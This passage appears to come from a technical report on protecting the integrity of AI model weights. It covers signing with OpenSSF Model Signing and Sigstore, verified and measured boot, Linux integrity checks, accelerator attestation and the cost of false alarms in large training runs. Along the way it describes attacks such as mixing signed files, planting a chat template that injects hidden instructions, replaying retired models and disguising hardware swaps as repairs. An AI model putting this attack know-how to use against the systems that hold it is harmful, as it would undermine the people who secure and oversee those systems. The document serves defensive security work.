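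Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if a model's files are signed separately, people can mix and match them. An attacker could combine this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid. Hashing the whole model as one block prevents this, but then a one-line change to the configuration means hashing everything again, and a user who needs only some of the files cannot check just those.

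OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) combines the two approaches by hashing each file and signing the list. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced the software library in April 2025, and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, described the file format in June. Signing a model takes five steps:

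1. The library hashes every file in the model's folder, using SHA-256 unless the user chooses otherwise.
2. It writes a manifest that pairs each file's path with its hash. The manifest follows in-toto, an existing standard for statements about software.
3. It signs the manifest and puts the manifest and signature together in an envelope, in a format called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope).
4. It wraps the envelope in a bundle with whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or certificate.
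5. It saves the bundle as a separate file, normally `model.sig`, and leaves the model's own files unchanged.

The verifier checks the signature, reads the list, hashes the files on disk again and compares each result with the list. Red Hat demonstrated this by deleting `config.json` from one of IBM's Granite models. Verification failed because the signature covers which files belong to the model as well as what they contain.

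The library's settings determine what counts as part of the model. According to the library's documentation, Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the library skips files used by the version-control system Git and stops with an error if it finds a symbolic link, a pointer to a file elsewhere that someone could later redirect. Users can exclude other paths, but the signer and verifier have to use the same exclusions. Anyone who can edit the verifier's settings might therefore be able to exempt a file from the check.

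A later version, described in Sigstore's *Releases*, can also ignore files in the folder that are not in the manifest. This is convenient if other programs leave logs or temporary files there, but dangerous if the program that loads the model also loads any adapter or code it finds in the folder, because an attacker can add a file without changing a signed one.

### What to sign besides the weights

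The small files that come with the weights can change a model's behaviour as much as the weights can. One is the chat template, which arranges the user's messages and the operator's instructions into the text the model receives.

| File | What it does | What an attacker could do if the signature leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Turns text into the numbered units the model reads | Change the numbering, so that the model reads different words from those the user typed |
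| Configuration | Sets the model's structure and, in some systems, which weights to load | Point the server to other weights |
| Chat template | Arranges messages and instructions for the model | Add a hidden instruction to every conversation |
| Adapter | Adds extra weights to the main ones | Change the model's behaviour while the main weights still match |
| Code supplied with the model | Runs when the model loads | Run malware on the server |

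Weight files can contain code too. Dhekne notes that files in some common Python formats, including pickle, can run a program while the computer is still reading them. The check therefore has to finish before loading begins.

An OMS signature covers every file in the table that is in the folder when the developer signs. Adapters often aren't in the folder, because another team makes them later and signs them separately. The server then has valid signatures for the base model and the adapter, but neither signature shows that anyone approved the two for use together. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) argues that adapters need a cryptographic link to their base model for this reason. A simple way to create that link is to put the approved base model and adapter in one folder and sign it.

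### Choosing a key

OMS lets the signer choose among several kinds of key, which differ mainly in what the verifier must know in advance and what an attacker must steal:

| What signs the manifest | What the verifier must already have | What an attacker must take over |
|---|---|---|
| A bare private key | The matching public key | The private key |
| A self-signed certificate, which attaches a name to the key on the signer's word alone | That certificate | The private key |
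| A certificate from a company or public authority | The authority's own certificate | The private key or the authority |
| Sigstore | The signer's expected identity and login provider, and Sigstore's own keys | The signer's account or automated workflow, or Sigstore |

The library can also use a private key that stays inside a hardware device. An attacker then has to steal the device or control the computer it is plugged into.

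OMS's developers recommend Sigstore, an open-source signing service that removes the need to guard a key for years. To sign a model, a person logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, or an automated job presents the identity its platform has given it. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the service then issues a certificate that ties this identity to the signature and lasts only long enough to sign one model. It records the certificate and signature in a public log, where entries can be added but not removed.

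The bundle stores the log entry, its timestamp and a proof that the entry is in the log. Years later, a verifier can use them to confirm that the signer made the signature while the certificate was valid.

A valid Sigstore signature proves very little on its own because anyone with a GitHub account can make one, so whoever verifies a file must specify whose signature to accept. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the guide to a later version of the library, requires users to configure verification because there are "no sensible defaults". OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), an interview with the project's lead, Mihai Maruseac, gives an example from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Several accounts there publish versions of Meta's Llama models, including Meta's own account and some run by security researchers who want to show that a familiar name is not enough. If those researchers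 signed their uploads, a verifier that accepted any valid signature would accept the uploads.

The expected identity can be an automated job instead of a person. For a job on GitHub, the identity includes the address of the file that defines the job, so a developer can reject models that an engineer signed by hand. Anyone who can edit that file can make the job sign something else, so the developer has to control changes to it as strictly as it would control a signing key.

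The verifier also needs a trustworthy source for the key or certificate. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the model, its signature and the certificate from NVIDIA's catalogue service. An attacker who controlled that service could replace all three, as with a hash stored beside the file. CoSAI's claim that the risk of a compromised distributor altering a signed model is "completely eliminated" is true only if the user got the certificate by another route or saved a copy before the attack. NVIDIA also advises users to check the hash of the verification program, which is sensible because a doctored program could approve anything.

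### Stolen keys and forged signatures

Someone who steals a private key can sign any model with it. The owner can revoke the key, but this helps only if the revocation reaches verifiers. A machine that saved the public key and never checks for updates will keep accepting models the thief signs. Revocation also casts doubt on models the owner signed before the theft, unless an independent timestamp shows that the signatures predate it.

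In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted their code while the company was building its software, and the company's own process then signed the result. CoSAI cites the attack as an example of a leaked signing key, but it is a poor one. It is still relevant to AI developers because it shows that an attacker who can alter a model before it is signed does not need the key. Google, which helped develop the library, therefore limits its assurance to models from uncompromised training infrastructure.

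Sigstore leaves no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the signer's account can still log in and sign. The main protection against this is a public log of every signature made through the service. A developer that monitors the log can notice a signature that none of its staff made. Monitoring can reveal a rogue insider's release only after it happens, although Sigstore suggests that the log stops insiders from releasing models in the company's name. In October 2025 Sigstore was still developing a program to monitor the log.

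Google's claim that the log ensures "any user would get the exact same model" seems too strong. A developer, or an attacker using its account, could sign two versions and send one only to a chosen customer. Both signatures would be in the log and pass verification. Investigators could discover this from the log, but they would have to compare the entries.

A developer that doesn't want to make public when it signs models can run a private copy of Sigstore. It then depends on its own staff to protect the log, and they may include the insider it is worried about.

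Attackers do not need to steal a signing key if they can calculate it, as an AI system did for one signature scheme in July 2026. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview started with two public keys set as challenges for HAWK-256 and, in a few hours on one server, recovered keys that could forge signatures. A separate team using GPT-5.6 attacked the same scheme by a different mathematical route. HAWK is only a candidate for a US standard, and the attacks affect no deployed system. The OMS library's own keys use elliptic curves, which rest on different mathematics, so these attacks do not work on them. Organisations that sign files in other ways may still use RSA, an older type of key that CyberScoop reports the US government will formally deprecate by 2030. A large enough quantum computer would also break elliptic-curve signatures.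 Developers therefore need to be able to change algorithms and re-sign stored models, which NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) calls crypto agility.

### An old model with a valid signature

An attacker can also use a genuine signature, in what security engineers call a replay. Suppose a developer releases a model, discovers that users can easily get round its safeguards, and publishes a corrected version. The old files still match their manifest, and the signature on the manifest is still valid, so the old folder will pass the check if someone puts it back on the server.

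Dhekne's tests confirmed that Modelstamp accepts a replay, and a basic OMS check does not prevent one either. The verifier gives the library a folder, a signature file and the signer's identity, but does not specify a version. For the same reason, if a company signs all its models under one identity, an attacker could deliver one of its models in place of another.

Sigstore's log helps only a little. It shows when the developer signed the old model, but the entry remains valid after a newer model comes out.

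The verifier needs its own record of which models are current. CoSAI describes an optional root hash, a single value computed from the manifest that identifies the whole model. An organisation can keep an allow-list of approved root hashes and remove a hash when it retires that model. The server then accepts only the models on the list, rather than anything a trusted party has ever signed. The list needs protection, because an attacker who can restore an old copy could make the server accept retired models again.

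Another approach is to put a version number in the signed manifest and have the server refuse any number lower than the last one it accepted. When Maruseac and colleagues introduced the OMS format, its section for such extra fields was not yet supported.

### Models without signatures and signatures without checks

Nobody seems to have published a current figure for the share of models that are signed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face, but did so more than a year before OMS existed. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) puts the number of models on Hugging Face at about 2 million, which gives an idea of how many there are to sign.

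The evidence on adoption comes from individual publishers. NVIDIA says it has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models, although IBM's *Signature verification* still calls the feature experimental. Maruseac said that by July 2026 the model-sharing site Kaggle was signing models during upload and verifying them on its own servers. A signature made at upload can reveal later changes to the model, but it doesn't show that the uploaded files are the ones training produced.

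A signature also has no effect unless someone checks it. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* acknowledges that the signing tools leave it to users to enforce verification when they deploy a model. *A Longitudinal Study of Usability in Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) warns that hard-to-use tools can lead people to misconfigure them or skip verification.

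Maruseac hopes that PyTorch and other programs that load models will eventually verify signatures themselves and stop if the check fails. In July 2026 this was still a plan. Sigstore has built an add-on that validates models for Kubernetes, which many companies use to run software across groups of machines.

Automatic checks have to treat a missing signature as a failure. Otherwise an attacker can replace the model and delete `model.sig`, and the replacement will look like one of the many models that were never signed. Refusing unsigned models may be impractical for a researcher who tries out dozens of downloads a week, but a server that runs a handful of approved models should do it.

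The next version of OMS could create a similar problem. Its developers want one file to hold many signed claims about a model, such as test scores or the training steps behind it. One proposal puts each claim on its own line. Maruseac points out that someone could delete a line and the remaining signatures would still be valid. An attacker could use this to hide an unfavourable test result.

### How long a check takes

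The signature adds almost no time, because it covers only a short list. Hashing takes much longer, because the program has to read every byte of the model. In Dhekne's tests, Modelstamp verified files at 307 to 312 MiB per second and took 3.3 seconds for a 1 GiB file, the largest tested. At 310 MiB per second, a one-terabyte checkpoint would take about 51 minutes, Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes about 80 minutes, and the full 14-terabyte checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model about 12 hours.

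These longer times depend on the speed staying the same for much bigger files. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) offers some support for this, reporting that an 8.6-gigabyte model took up to 26 seconds to hash on a CPU, the computer's main processor. That is about 330 megabytes a second, almost the same as Dhekne's rate, though for the slowest hash function tested.

Spoczynski and Melara's estimates are harder to reconcile. They say that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on a CPU can take several minutes, but also that hashing 10,000 models averaging 50 gigabytes would take 50 to 100 hours. The second estimate implies a speed of 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes a second, at which a 100-gigabyte model would take about a minute. An organisation should measure the speed on its own machines before deciding how often to check.

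SHA-256 is slow on large files because it processes them in order. Each step mixes the next small block of data with the result so far, so extra processor cores cannot speed up the hashing of a single file. The OMS library can cut files into one-gigabyte shards and hash them in parallel, but this makes the manifest longer. It also supports BLAKE3, a hash function designed for parallel work.

A 12-hour check is too slow for a large training run that reloads its weights eight or nine times a day, but its machines can divide the hashing in the same way as the checkpoint. If a thousand machines each hash their own 14-gigabyte share at Dhekne's speed, they finish in about 43 seconds, provided that the storage system can supply the data fast enough.

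### Hashing on graphics processors

Models run on GPUs, which can do thousands of calculations at once, so researchers have tried hashing files on them too. Some systems load weights from storage straight into GPU memory, and hashing them there could also avoid the longer route that a check on the CPU would require.

Sentry, which Gan and Ghodsi built for NVIDIA GPUs, replaces the single chain of steps with a Merkle tree. It cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes each one independently. It then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until one hash is left. An 8.6-gigabyte model has about a million blocks, so this takes about 20 rounds. If one block changes, only the hashes on its path to the top need recomputing.

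Gan and Ghodsi's headline speed-up of 269 times over a CPU is for SHA-3. The gain is smaller for SHA-256, which OMS uses by default, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. The SHA-256 speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 30 times on the main test GPU, an RTX A6000, and reached 52 times on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The CPU hashed each model sequentially, and the gap would probably have been narrower if it had hashed shards in parallel.

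The fastest version of Sentry reads the weights in place in GPU memory and needed only 54 megabytes of extra space for the 8.6-gigabyte model. A simpler version first copied the weights into one continuous block, so it needed room for a second copy of the model, which would be a serious problem on a GPU that the model already fills.

Sentry can also check datasets, even though training programs shuffle the data. It hashes each item and combines the hashes using a form of addition that gives the same total in any order. But the total is complete only after the program has read the whole dataset. By then, the model has already trained on the data once, and if the check fails, the developer has to discard that work.

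For models, Sentry checks the weights in GPU memory rather than the files on disk, so it catches any changes made to them while loading. The tokenizer, configuration and chat template need a separate check. If the weights came in a format that can run code, that code may have run before Sentry started. Sentry also copies the private signing key into GPU memory when it signs a model, so the key loses the protection a hardware device would give it.

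Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, designed a similar system meant to run on GPUs from different makers, with code tuned for Intel's Xe processors. If a model is too big for the GPU's memory, the system loads and hashes it one piece at a time, freeing the memory after each piece, then combines the hashes in a Merkle tree.

They say that this cuts the time for a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, but give no timings. The claim is plausible. They give the connection between the computer and the GPU a maximum speed of 32 gigabytes a second, so moving 100 gigabytes would take at least three seconds. They also mention a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which could apply only to data already in GPU memory.

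Their sample code for loading a model in PyTorch hashes the file and immediately records the model as verified, without comparing the hash with any reference value. It checks signatures only if the user supplies keys. The sample is an abbreviated illustration, but anyone who copied it as printed and supplied no keys would have a loader that accepts every model. The code also reads the file once to hash it and again to load it, so an attacker with access to the disk could change the file in between.

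## Checking a machine's parts, and halting when one has changed

Someone who replaces the program that verifies a model's signature can get any model approved. Replacing the operating system that runs the program, or the firmware that starts the operating system, can have the same effect. An organisation therefore has to check the machine as well as the model, beginning with the first code that runs after power-on.

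### Verified boot and measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Firmware on the main board runs first and loads a bootloader, a small program that finds the operating system. The bootloader loads the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel starts everything else. Each stage controls the machine while it runs, so an altered bootloader can load an altered kernel, which can hide both changes from any program that looks for them. Each stage therefore has to check the next one before running it.

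In verified boot, each stage checks the signature on the next and runs it only if the check passes. Secure Boot, the version on most PCs and servers, also keeps a deny-list of signed software that was later found to be dangerous. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next, records the hash where later software cannot overwrite it, and then runs the next stage whatever the hash is.

Verified boot stops an altered stage immediately, without needing another computer to check it. But it accepts anything with a trusted signature, so an attacker can replay an old bootloader with a known flaw, much like an old signed model, unless the deny-list covers it. Measured boot would record the old bootloader's hash, and a verifier set to expect the current version would detect the mismatch. However, measured boot doesn't block an altered stage on its own. Every legitimate update changes the recorded values,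 so someone has to keep the reference values current. The two methods work well together, and many machines use both.

### How a TPM combines measurements

Most PCs and servers keep these records in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is a small security chip or an equivalent function inside the processor. Software cannot write a value of its choice into the TPM's boot registers. It can only send a measurement, which the TPM combines with the value already there:

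new value = *H*(old value followed by measurement)

Suppose a register starts at zero and the firmware, bootloader and kernel have the measurements *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃. The register ends at *H*(*H*(*H*(0, *m*₁), *m*₂), *m*₃), which depends on all three measurements and on their order.

Real values are too long to follow by eye, so the example below replaces *H* with a toy rule that multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement, and keeps the last three digits. In the second run, an attacker has changed only the bootloader.

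| Stage | Measurement, approved machine | Register | Measurement, altered machine | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 000 | – | 000 |
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Bootloader | 835 | 719 | 127 | 011 |
| Kernel | 290 | 323 | 290 | 367 |

The kernel is the same in both runs, but the altered machine ends at 367 instead of 323. Measuring the approved kernel before the approved bootloader would give a third result, 053.

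The altered bootloader could try to hide by sending a false measurement for the kernel. This is easy under the toy rule, because a measurement of 246 would bring the register back to 323. With SHA-256, finding a measurement that produces the approved value is as hard as finding a second file with a given hash, which is computationally infeasible. The bootloader also can't remove its own measurement, because the firmware recorded it before the bootloader ran, and it stays in the register until the machine restarts. This assumes that the first code to run is sound, and attackers have sometimes compromised that code.

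A single final value can't show which stage changed, so the machine also keeps an ordinary log of the separate measurements. A verifier repeats the calculation from the log and checks that the result matches the value in the TPM. If an attacker has edited the log, the two won't match.

An organisation can act on the result in two ways. In attestation, the TPM signs its register values together with a random number from the verifier, and the verifier decides whether to trust the machine. In sealing, the TPM holds a key and releases it only if the registers contain the approved values. If that key decrypts the weights, an altered machine will still start but can't decrypt them. A routine firmware update also blocks decryption until an administrator seals the key to the new values.

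### Checking files as Linux reads them

Boot checks usually end with the kernel, but a server uses thousands of other programs and library files. On Linux, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can check these when a program opens them. Its appraisal feature compares each file with a hash or signature in the file's metadata. If they don't match, the program that tried to open the file gets a "Permission denied" error, according to the IMA documentation, and the system log records the failure.

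When IMA enforces hashes, the kernel checks a file's hash whenever a program reads the file and updates the hash whenever a program writes to it. If an intruder changes a file on the running system, the kernel therefore updates the hash to match. The hash protects only against changes made elsewhere, such as on a drive removed from the machine, and only if the attacker can't also rewrite the metadata. A companion feature, EVM, uses a key to protect the metadata. Signatures are stricter because nobody can change a signed file and keep its signature valid without the private key. *IMA and EVM Concepts*, part of the IMA documentation, advises keeping that key off the machine. Finished weights never need to change in place, so signatures suit them better.

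IMA's protection depends on its settings as well as its cryptography. Android's copy of the kernel code has four settings: off, log, fix and enforce. In fix mode, the kernel replaces missing or incorrect hashes with new ones. Administrators need this when they first set up a machine, but a server left in fix mode would accept any file an attacker put on it. Debian's *ima_appraise.c* shows that the kernel ignores a request for a weaker setting at start-up if Secure Boot is on.

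Another Linux feature, dm-verity, protects a whole read-only disk or partition. It divides the data into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and builds a tree of hashes over them. With SHA-256, 128 hashes fit in one block, so each block of hashes covers 128 blocks below it. For the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3, the tree would have five layers and take up about 12 gigabytes, less than 1% of the model's size.

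When a program reads a block, the kernel hashes it and follows the hash tree up to a single root hash. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* warns that the root hash has to be trustworthy, because the scheme has no other source of authenticity. An administrator can configure the kernel to require a signature on the root hash. If verified boot has already checked the kernel, requiring this signature extends the chain of checks from the firmware to the weights.

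With this design, the server doesn't have to wait 80 minutes for a full check before it starts loading a model, although it still hashes every block it reads. Because it hashes the data on the way to the program, an attacker can't swap the file between the check and the load. Administrators can accidentally lose this protection by turning on an option, meant for slow machines, that checks each block only the first time the kernel reads it from the disk. A malicious drive could then supply the right data the first time and different data later.

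A third feature, fs-verity, builds the same kind of tree for a single file on a disk that is otherwise writable. The kernel makes the file read-only and returns an error if any part no longer matches the tree. But an attacker who can replace the whole file can give the new one a valid tree. So the program that loads the model has to get the file's hash from the kernel, which supplies it without rereading the file, and compare the hash with a reference value.

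### Recognising a replaced part

Software can list the parts in a machine by asking each for its model and serial number, but a counterfeit part can give any answer, just as a counterfeit USB stick can. It is harder to imitate a part with a private key inside it, which the manufacturer can fix permanently in the chip by burning microscopic fuses. In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that do a model's arithmetic, to use such keys as their "unforgeable identity". An organisation could use them like this:

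1. When an accelerator arrives, staff add its public key to a list of approved parts.
2. Each time the machine starts, a verifier on another machine sends the accelerator a new random number.
3. The accelerator signs the number together with measurements of its firmware.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the public key on the list and compares the measurements with reference values.

A substitute accelerator fails at the last step because it doesn't have the key. In USB authentication, rewritten firmware could use the genuine key to sign a false description of the device. The accelerator avoids this weakness if its hardware measures the firmware before it runs.

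A manufacturer's certificate shows that a chip is genuine, but an attacker can buy a genuine chip of the same model, tamper with the board around it and install it. The organisation's own list is stronger evidence because it ties the machine to particular chips, but it is hard to maintain when parts in a large cluster keep failing. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, mostly from hardware. Replacing parts is therefore routine, and an attacker could disguise a substitution as a repair. The list offers no protection against a technician who can both fit a part and add it to the list, so a second person should have to approve each new entry.

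The key also provides no evidence about the components around the chip. Someone could alter the board or add a component to it without touching the accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues call for physically inspecting critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

### What happens after a failed check

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually known as SP 800-53, has a control for automated responses to integrity violations, SI-7(5). It tells organisations to have the system shut down, restart or apply another measure of their choice when it finds a violation. NIST's examples include reversing the change and sending an alert, so a system can satisfy the control without halting.

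The possible responses differ greatly in what they cost when the alarm is false:

| Response | Example | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log | dm-verity records a bad block but lets the program read it | Almost nothing |
| Alert | A monitoring tool notifies the security team | Staff time, and less attention for the next alert |
| Refuse | IMA denies access to a file, or USBGuard blocks a device | One file or device is unavailable |
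| Quarantine | A training system drops a suspect accelerator and carries on | Some computing capacity |
| Halt | dm-verity restarts the machine or stops its kernel | Everything the machine was doing, and sometimes the work of machines that depend on it |
| Erase keys | An accelerator wipes its secrets when it detects tampering | The use of the part until someone gives it new keys, if that is possible |

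By default, dm-verity fails any read of a damaged block, and the program has to handle the error. An administrator can instead set it to restart the machine or cause a kernel panic, in which the kernel stops all work. Restarting can trap the machine in a loop if it needs the damaged block every time it starts, and according to the kernel documentation, other software has to prevent this. Android phones restart once and then switch to failing reads of the damaged data.

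The open-source program usbkill, first released in 2015, shuts a computer down when someone plugs in a USB device that isn't on its list or unplugs one that was already connected. It is for people who fear that someone will seize their laptop while it is unlocked, because after a shutdown an encrypted disk can't be read without its password or key. As with USBGuard, a device that imitates one on the list gets past it.

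Erasing an accelerator's keys when it detects someone opening it is mainly a defence against theft, because it keeps the weights secret. Refusing to work with the accelerator would usually be enough to prevent substitution. Erasing the identity key also helps prevent substitution, because a tampered accelerator without that key can no longer pass as an approved one.

Official requirements for automatic responses are fairly light. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, sorts its requirements into classes, and its *System and Information Integrity* includes SI-7(5) only in Class D. Class C services must run integrity checks and connect them to their incident response, but the response need not be automatic. They must, however, shut down or restart when a test finds that a security function isn't working properly. The difference is reasonable, because a failed security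 function can undermine every other check, whereas an altered file may affect only one program.

### Why halt, and who else can then stop the machine

One reason to fail closed is that if someone has changed the kernel, nobody can rely on anything the machine reports afterwards, including its logs and alerts. If the machine keeps running during the investigation, an intruder also has time to destroy evidence and use any keys stored on it. When the changed part is a model, carrying on can do more harm than halting. People notice a stopped server and can restart it, but a swapped model might answer questions for months before anyone suspects it. And if a system carries on when it can't complete a check, an attacker only has to break the check, which is usually easier than getting a changed part past it.

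The main objection is that failing closed lets an attacker stop the system at will. Changing one byte on a disk protected by dm-verity in panic mode is enough to bring the machine down. How serious this is depends on what the attacker could already do. Someone who can write to the disk could also erase it, so the halt adds little to their power. A visitor who can reach a USB port but has no password gains much more if plugging in an unknown stick shuts the machine down.

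The objection is stronger when many machines depend on each other. Most large training systems are synchronous, meaning the run makes progress only while all the GPUs are working. Halting one server can therefore stop tens of thousands of GPUs, and an attacker or a faulty part can cause this by tripping a single check.

Frequent halts can also lead people to switch the check off. Operators who have lost several nights to false alarms will want to change the setting from panic to log, and an attacker might cause false alarms to get them to do so. The market pressure that Banerjee and Aarne describe also encourages operators to switch the check off.

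An altered machine should still stop handling weights, but the halt should affect as little as possible, and a replacement should be ready. A training system can drop one server and move its share of the work to a spare that has passed the same checks. This takes planning, and some problems remain unsolved. For example, Thiergart and colleagues want encryption devices between sites to fail closed, but list how to provide backups for them as an open question.

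### What false alarms would cost in a large training run

Nearly all the changes that a large cluster detects will be accidents. Some are obvious, such as a dead memory chip, but others are silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip produces a wrong result without signalling an error. NIST also treats such faults as a security matter in its draft guide to data centres for AI, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). According to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the threats covered by the guide include silent data corruption, insiders and attacks on firmware.

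Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six of 419 unexpected interruptions during training to silent data corruption. It also cites Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

In the later Meta job on 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 37 interruptions from numerical errors or silent corruption. They traced all 37 to seven servers, but some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. A crude attempt to sabotage the weights could look much the same, so an organisation that treated every such event as an attack would mostly be investigating broken hardware.

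Halting also takes up a larger share of training time as the cluster grows. For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes and up to 10 minutes to restart the whole job. That leaves as little as 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%. *From Detection to Recovery* cites a lower estimate of one failure every 30 minutes, which would leave about 67% with the same restart time.

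Even a very reliable integrity check would add to this. If each of the 100,000 GPUs had one check a day, and one check in 10,000 gave a false alarm, the job would halt ten times a day. At 10 minutes each, the halts would take up 7% of the day. Meta's remedy for ordinary failures would also help with these. Salpekar and colleagues divide the job into groups that each train a copy of the model, and restart only the group with the failed part. This cuts the stall to 3 minutes and raises effective training time to 80%.

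When most alarms are false, repeating a suspicious step takes much less time than halting the run. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the training system immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums from each chip to find the source of any corruption. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and only 6% of those repeats revealed a real hardware fault. At that rate, 100,000 steps would produce about 250 alarms, about 235 of them false. If each step takes 20 seconds, the average in Meta's tests, repeating 250 steps would take less than an hour and a half. Stopping for 10 minutes at every alarm would take almost 42 hours.

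A hash comparison should do far better than that, because it doesn't have to decide which measurements look odd. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) identifies two sources of false alarms in checks on GPU calculations: rounding, which forces a check to tolerate small differences, and faults in the checker itself. File hashes involve no rounding, but a defective processor can still compute the wrong hash for a genuine file, which is a particular concern for systems such as Sentry that hash weights on GPUs. An out-of-date reference value also produces a false alarm. When a failing disk causes a mismatch, the file really has changed, though nobody attacked it. dm-verity can repair such damage from spare data, and it checks the repaired block against the original hash before using it.

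The sensible response to a mismatch is to withhold the model while repeating the check on another machine. This keeps a swapped file from running and causes only a few minutes' delay if the first checker was faulty.

Defective GPUs can be hard to identify. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 GPUs that were silently corrupting data in the clusters of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In the company's experience, standard stress tests miss more than 60% of such GPUs. Error counters, temperatures and clock speeds all looked normal. When the researchers repeated the work that had exposed the fault, some GPUs went wrong every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. Testing before deployment caught only a quarter of the company's confirmed cases, while 40% appeared about a year into service. A GPU can therefore have the right key and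 firmware and still compute wrong answers.

ByteDance's system, SDCHunter, splits a training job into two copies that process identical data and compares hashes of their intermediate results. This adds about 3% to the running time and finds the part of the cluster where the copies differ. The company removes that part, resumes training within an hour, and then tests its GPUs individually offline. The method requires deterministic training, in which healthy machines given the same input produce exactly the same bits. Zheng and colleagues found that determinism slowed training by less than 0.01%. The same comparison could expose a GPU that someone had tampered with, but only if it produced wrong results during the test.

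Waiting for visible damage is risky, however. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into the training of two language models, each with fewer than 140 million parameters. The most lasting harm came from errors in the calculations that determine which parts of a text the model relates to each other. These errors barely changed the model's score at the time, so someone watching only the score would probably have missed them. Larger models may react differently.

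### What the SL5 draft asks of accelerators

Thiergart and colleagues' draft of March 2026 adds its requirements to the controls in SP 800-53. The accelerator requirements apply in what they call Weight Enclaves, the isolated networks of machines with direct access to the most sensitive models:

| Control | What the draft asks |
|---|---|
| SI-7(9), boot process | Accelerators check their own start-up, beginning from a hardware root of trust, and keep the measurements for attestation |
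| SI-7(10), firmware | They accept only firmware with the manufacturer's signature, which they check with keys built into the chip |
| SI-7(15), code | They run only signed code, down to the small programs for individual operations |
| IA-3, identity | They prove their identity and configuration to remote parties, and authenticate each other before exchanging data |
| SR-9, tampering | They resist and detect physical tampering wherever they hold unencrypted data, and may erase sensitive data in response |

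An accelerator should protect itself from the computer it is plugged into, so that even an intruder with full control of that computer cannot install unsigned firmware. Thiergart and colleagues stress this because the firmware carries out all the other protections, and an attacker who replaced it could switch them off. These demands go well beyond normal government requirements for cloud services. FedRAMP lists boot checks and firmware protection but includes neither in any of its classes, and it requires signed code only in Class D.

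Old firmware with a known flaw still has a valid signature from the manufacturer, so the verifier must require the current version during attestation. The organisation also has to trust the manufacturer to protect its signing key.

Thiergart and colleagues worry that, even with signed code, an attacker could combine several approved operations to leak data. They suggest having the firmware enforce an approved order of operations, or allowing only larger programs that someone has checked as a whole. Both ideas address theft more than substitution. Weights are data, not code, so an accelerator could meet every requirement in the table and still run approved code on a swapped model. To prevent that, the signed program that loads the weights has to check them against a signed manifest. The loader is a natural place for this check because the draft already requires all code in the enclave to be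 tested and signed.

Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the host's processor for memory isolation and code verification, which the accelerator should control itself. Makers of commercial products also don't claim protection against physical attacks. A research design from 2024, Ascend-CC, removes the need to trust the host's processor, but new hardware features take years to reach the market. The draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

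The draft says organisations should verify attestations continuously and keep the results in a tamper-evident log. But it has no guidance of its own on SI-7(5), the control for automated responses, so it doesn't specify what to do when an accelerator fails attestation. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full standard on existing government baselines, which may fill the gap. Until then, each developer has to decide whether to remove only the accelerator that failed or stop the whole run.

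## Checkpoints and training data: integrity when files keep changing

A server that runs a finished model can compare the weights with a previously approved hash. A training run has no such hash for the weights it will produce, because every step changes them to values nobody knows in advance. For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne consider verification much harder during training than afterwards.

Saved checkpoints are the easier part because the files stop changing once the training program has written them. The program can hash every shard and sign the list of hashes immediately. After a crash, it checks the shards against that list before reloading them, which exposes a swap made in the meantime. But if an intruder alters the weights in a GPU's memory between two checkpoints, the program will save, hash and sign the altered weights, and every later check will pass.

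### Why an outsider cannot recompute the weights

Ordinary software has a remedy for a compromised build machine, which is to build the program again somewhere else and compare the results. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, argue that this remedy fails for trained models:

1. A hash shows that a file is the one its producer hashed, but not how the producer made it.
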